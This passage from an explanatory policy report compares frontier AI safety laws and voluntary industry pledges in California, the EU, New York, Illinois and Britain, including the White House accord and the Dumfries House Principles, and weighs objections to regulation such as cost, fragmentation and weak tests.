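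In November the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long study of how California should carry out the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Scott Singer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they claim. Its summary doesn't declare any company compliant or in breach. It treats basic questions as open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

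Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They disclose that one of them has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and penalise them for not complying with its requests for information. Such a request opens an inquiry and doesn't imply a breach. As far as the public record shows, no authority had found a breach of any of the four laws by early December 2026. There could be no findings under the New York and Illinois laws, which hadn't taken effect. In California and the EU, the lack of findings is weak evidence that companies are complying, because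 the laws are new, reports are confidential and there are no routine audits, so authorities would find few breaches even if companies were breaking the law.

### What the newer pledges would let anyone check

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments, though NVIDIA joined only after the summit. Microsoft and Amazon signed in Seoul but are not among the accord's signatories. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text has four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

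The accord includes an auditor and a board committee, which no company promised in Seoul. The commitments made there allowed a company to say it had no outside check. But unlike those commitments, the accord's four layers include no thresholds and no promise to halt. The auditor also reports to the board committee, so the public may never see the findings.

Two months later, on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord. The companies had agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the wording that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*,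 calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests it could also be legally enforced, since the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public promise. Cato likes the accord's flexibility but asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", and whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action. It worries that a government with no defined powers could impose whatever sanctions it liked, which can be worse for a company than a small fixed fine.

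The Dumfries House Principles appeared on 4 December at a reception held by King Charles III at Buckingham Palace. The Ditchley Foundation, which promotes ties between Britain and America, coordinated the text after the king brought AI leaders together in Scotland in September. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft among the signatories.

ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) gives all ten principles. One describes prudence at the frontier as common sense and calls for rigorous tests of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Others state that people should stay responsible for decisions to kill, to sentence or to deny medical care, and that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design", in the English wording from the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil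 principles*. The text expressly avoids prescribing a system of regulation. A company could endorse all ten principles without changing its practices, and outsiders could not show that it had broken any of them.

Finland's "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" asks for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. By late September, more than 20 countries supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, but the United States, China and Britain did not, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, urged his government to sign and to negotiate with Washington over how to apply it. Most leading developers are based in the United States or China, whose governments have not backed the call. The call is also a declaration by states, so companies would not be bound by it until a country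 turned it into law.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has instead proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he wants G20 leaders to sign at a summit in November 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the developers that the Finnish call doesn't cover. 10 Downing Street says UK AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion. President Trump has dismissed the need for such guardrails. The Associated Press (2026) also reports that UK AISI's American counterpart has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, which would limit what it could check even if Trump signed.

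| Pledge | Date for companies | Document | Checker | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments | Paris summit, February 2025 | Safety framework | None | None |
| White House accord | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Announcement of a process for controls | An auditor that the company hires | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles | None | None | None | None |
| Finnish call | None until a country legislates | None until a country legislates | For each country to decide | For each country to decide |
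| Manchester Compact | None so far | Standards still to come | "Independent experts", not yet named | None proposed so far |

The accord is the only one of the newer texts that anyone can use soon to show that a company has broken a commitment. By January, readers will be able to check whether each of the six companies has named an auditor, but not whether the auditor found any problems.

### The objections to law

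Cost is the objection with the most visible evidence. Companies have sometimes delayed new models in the EU and Britain or never released them there, according to the summary of a June 2026 report by Lidiard and colleagues for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Delays can have causes other than regulation, and Britain has had no frontier AI law that could explain them. The American laws seem to cost companies less. They exempt small developers from most duties and let companies use a system card they would have published anyway as their report. Illinois's law will cost more, because developers there must pay for audits and share the costs of the agency that administers it.

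Some lawyers worry about fragmentation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. The differences between these three states' laws are small, however, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours would meet all their ordinary deadlines. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. OpenAI has endorsed using the shared approach as the basis for a national standard and calls this "reverse federalism".

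The possibility that state AI laws will not survive federal opposition creates more uncertainty for companies than the differences among those laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government fears a chilling effect on AI development and has actively opposed state laws on frontier models. KPMG (2026) warns that some state laws may face challenges under a presidential order. If the federal government instead creates an equivalent reporting system, California can accept reports made under that system in place of its own. Illinois will do the same only if the federal system also includes independent audits.

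Legal duties can also make disclosure worse, which is a more serious problem. Once a state can fine a company for breaking its framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove anything specific from it. Gallagher sees this in the thin compliance framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53. If she is right, Anthropic's fuller Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company could probably break it without breaching its SB 53 duty to follow the compliance framework.

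Newsom's recommendation that the state set the baseline itself would remove much of that incentive, because a company couldn't lower its legal obligations by writing less. In September, Newsom also signed two laws that create a framework for independent audits and a registry of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

State-set standards face the last objection, that the tests aren't good enough to enforce. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave society exposed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, concludes that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Existing American laws mostly follow that approach. A court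 doesn't need to know how dangerous a model is to establish whether a report came out on time or whether the company followed its own procedure.

Newsom's recommendations include a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which a model designs its successor without human input. To enforce a cap, the state would have to measure how much of a developer's research its models do, but Anthropic's own task-based tests of research ability had stopped registering improvements by August. An emergency shutdown after a break-in would be easier to defend in court, because officials could point to something the model had already done.
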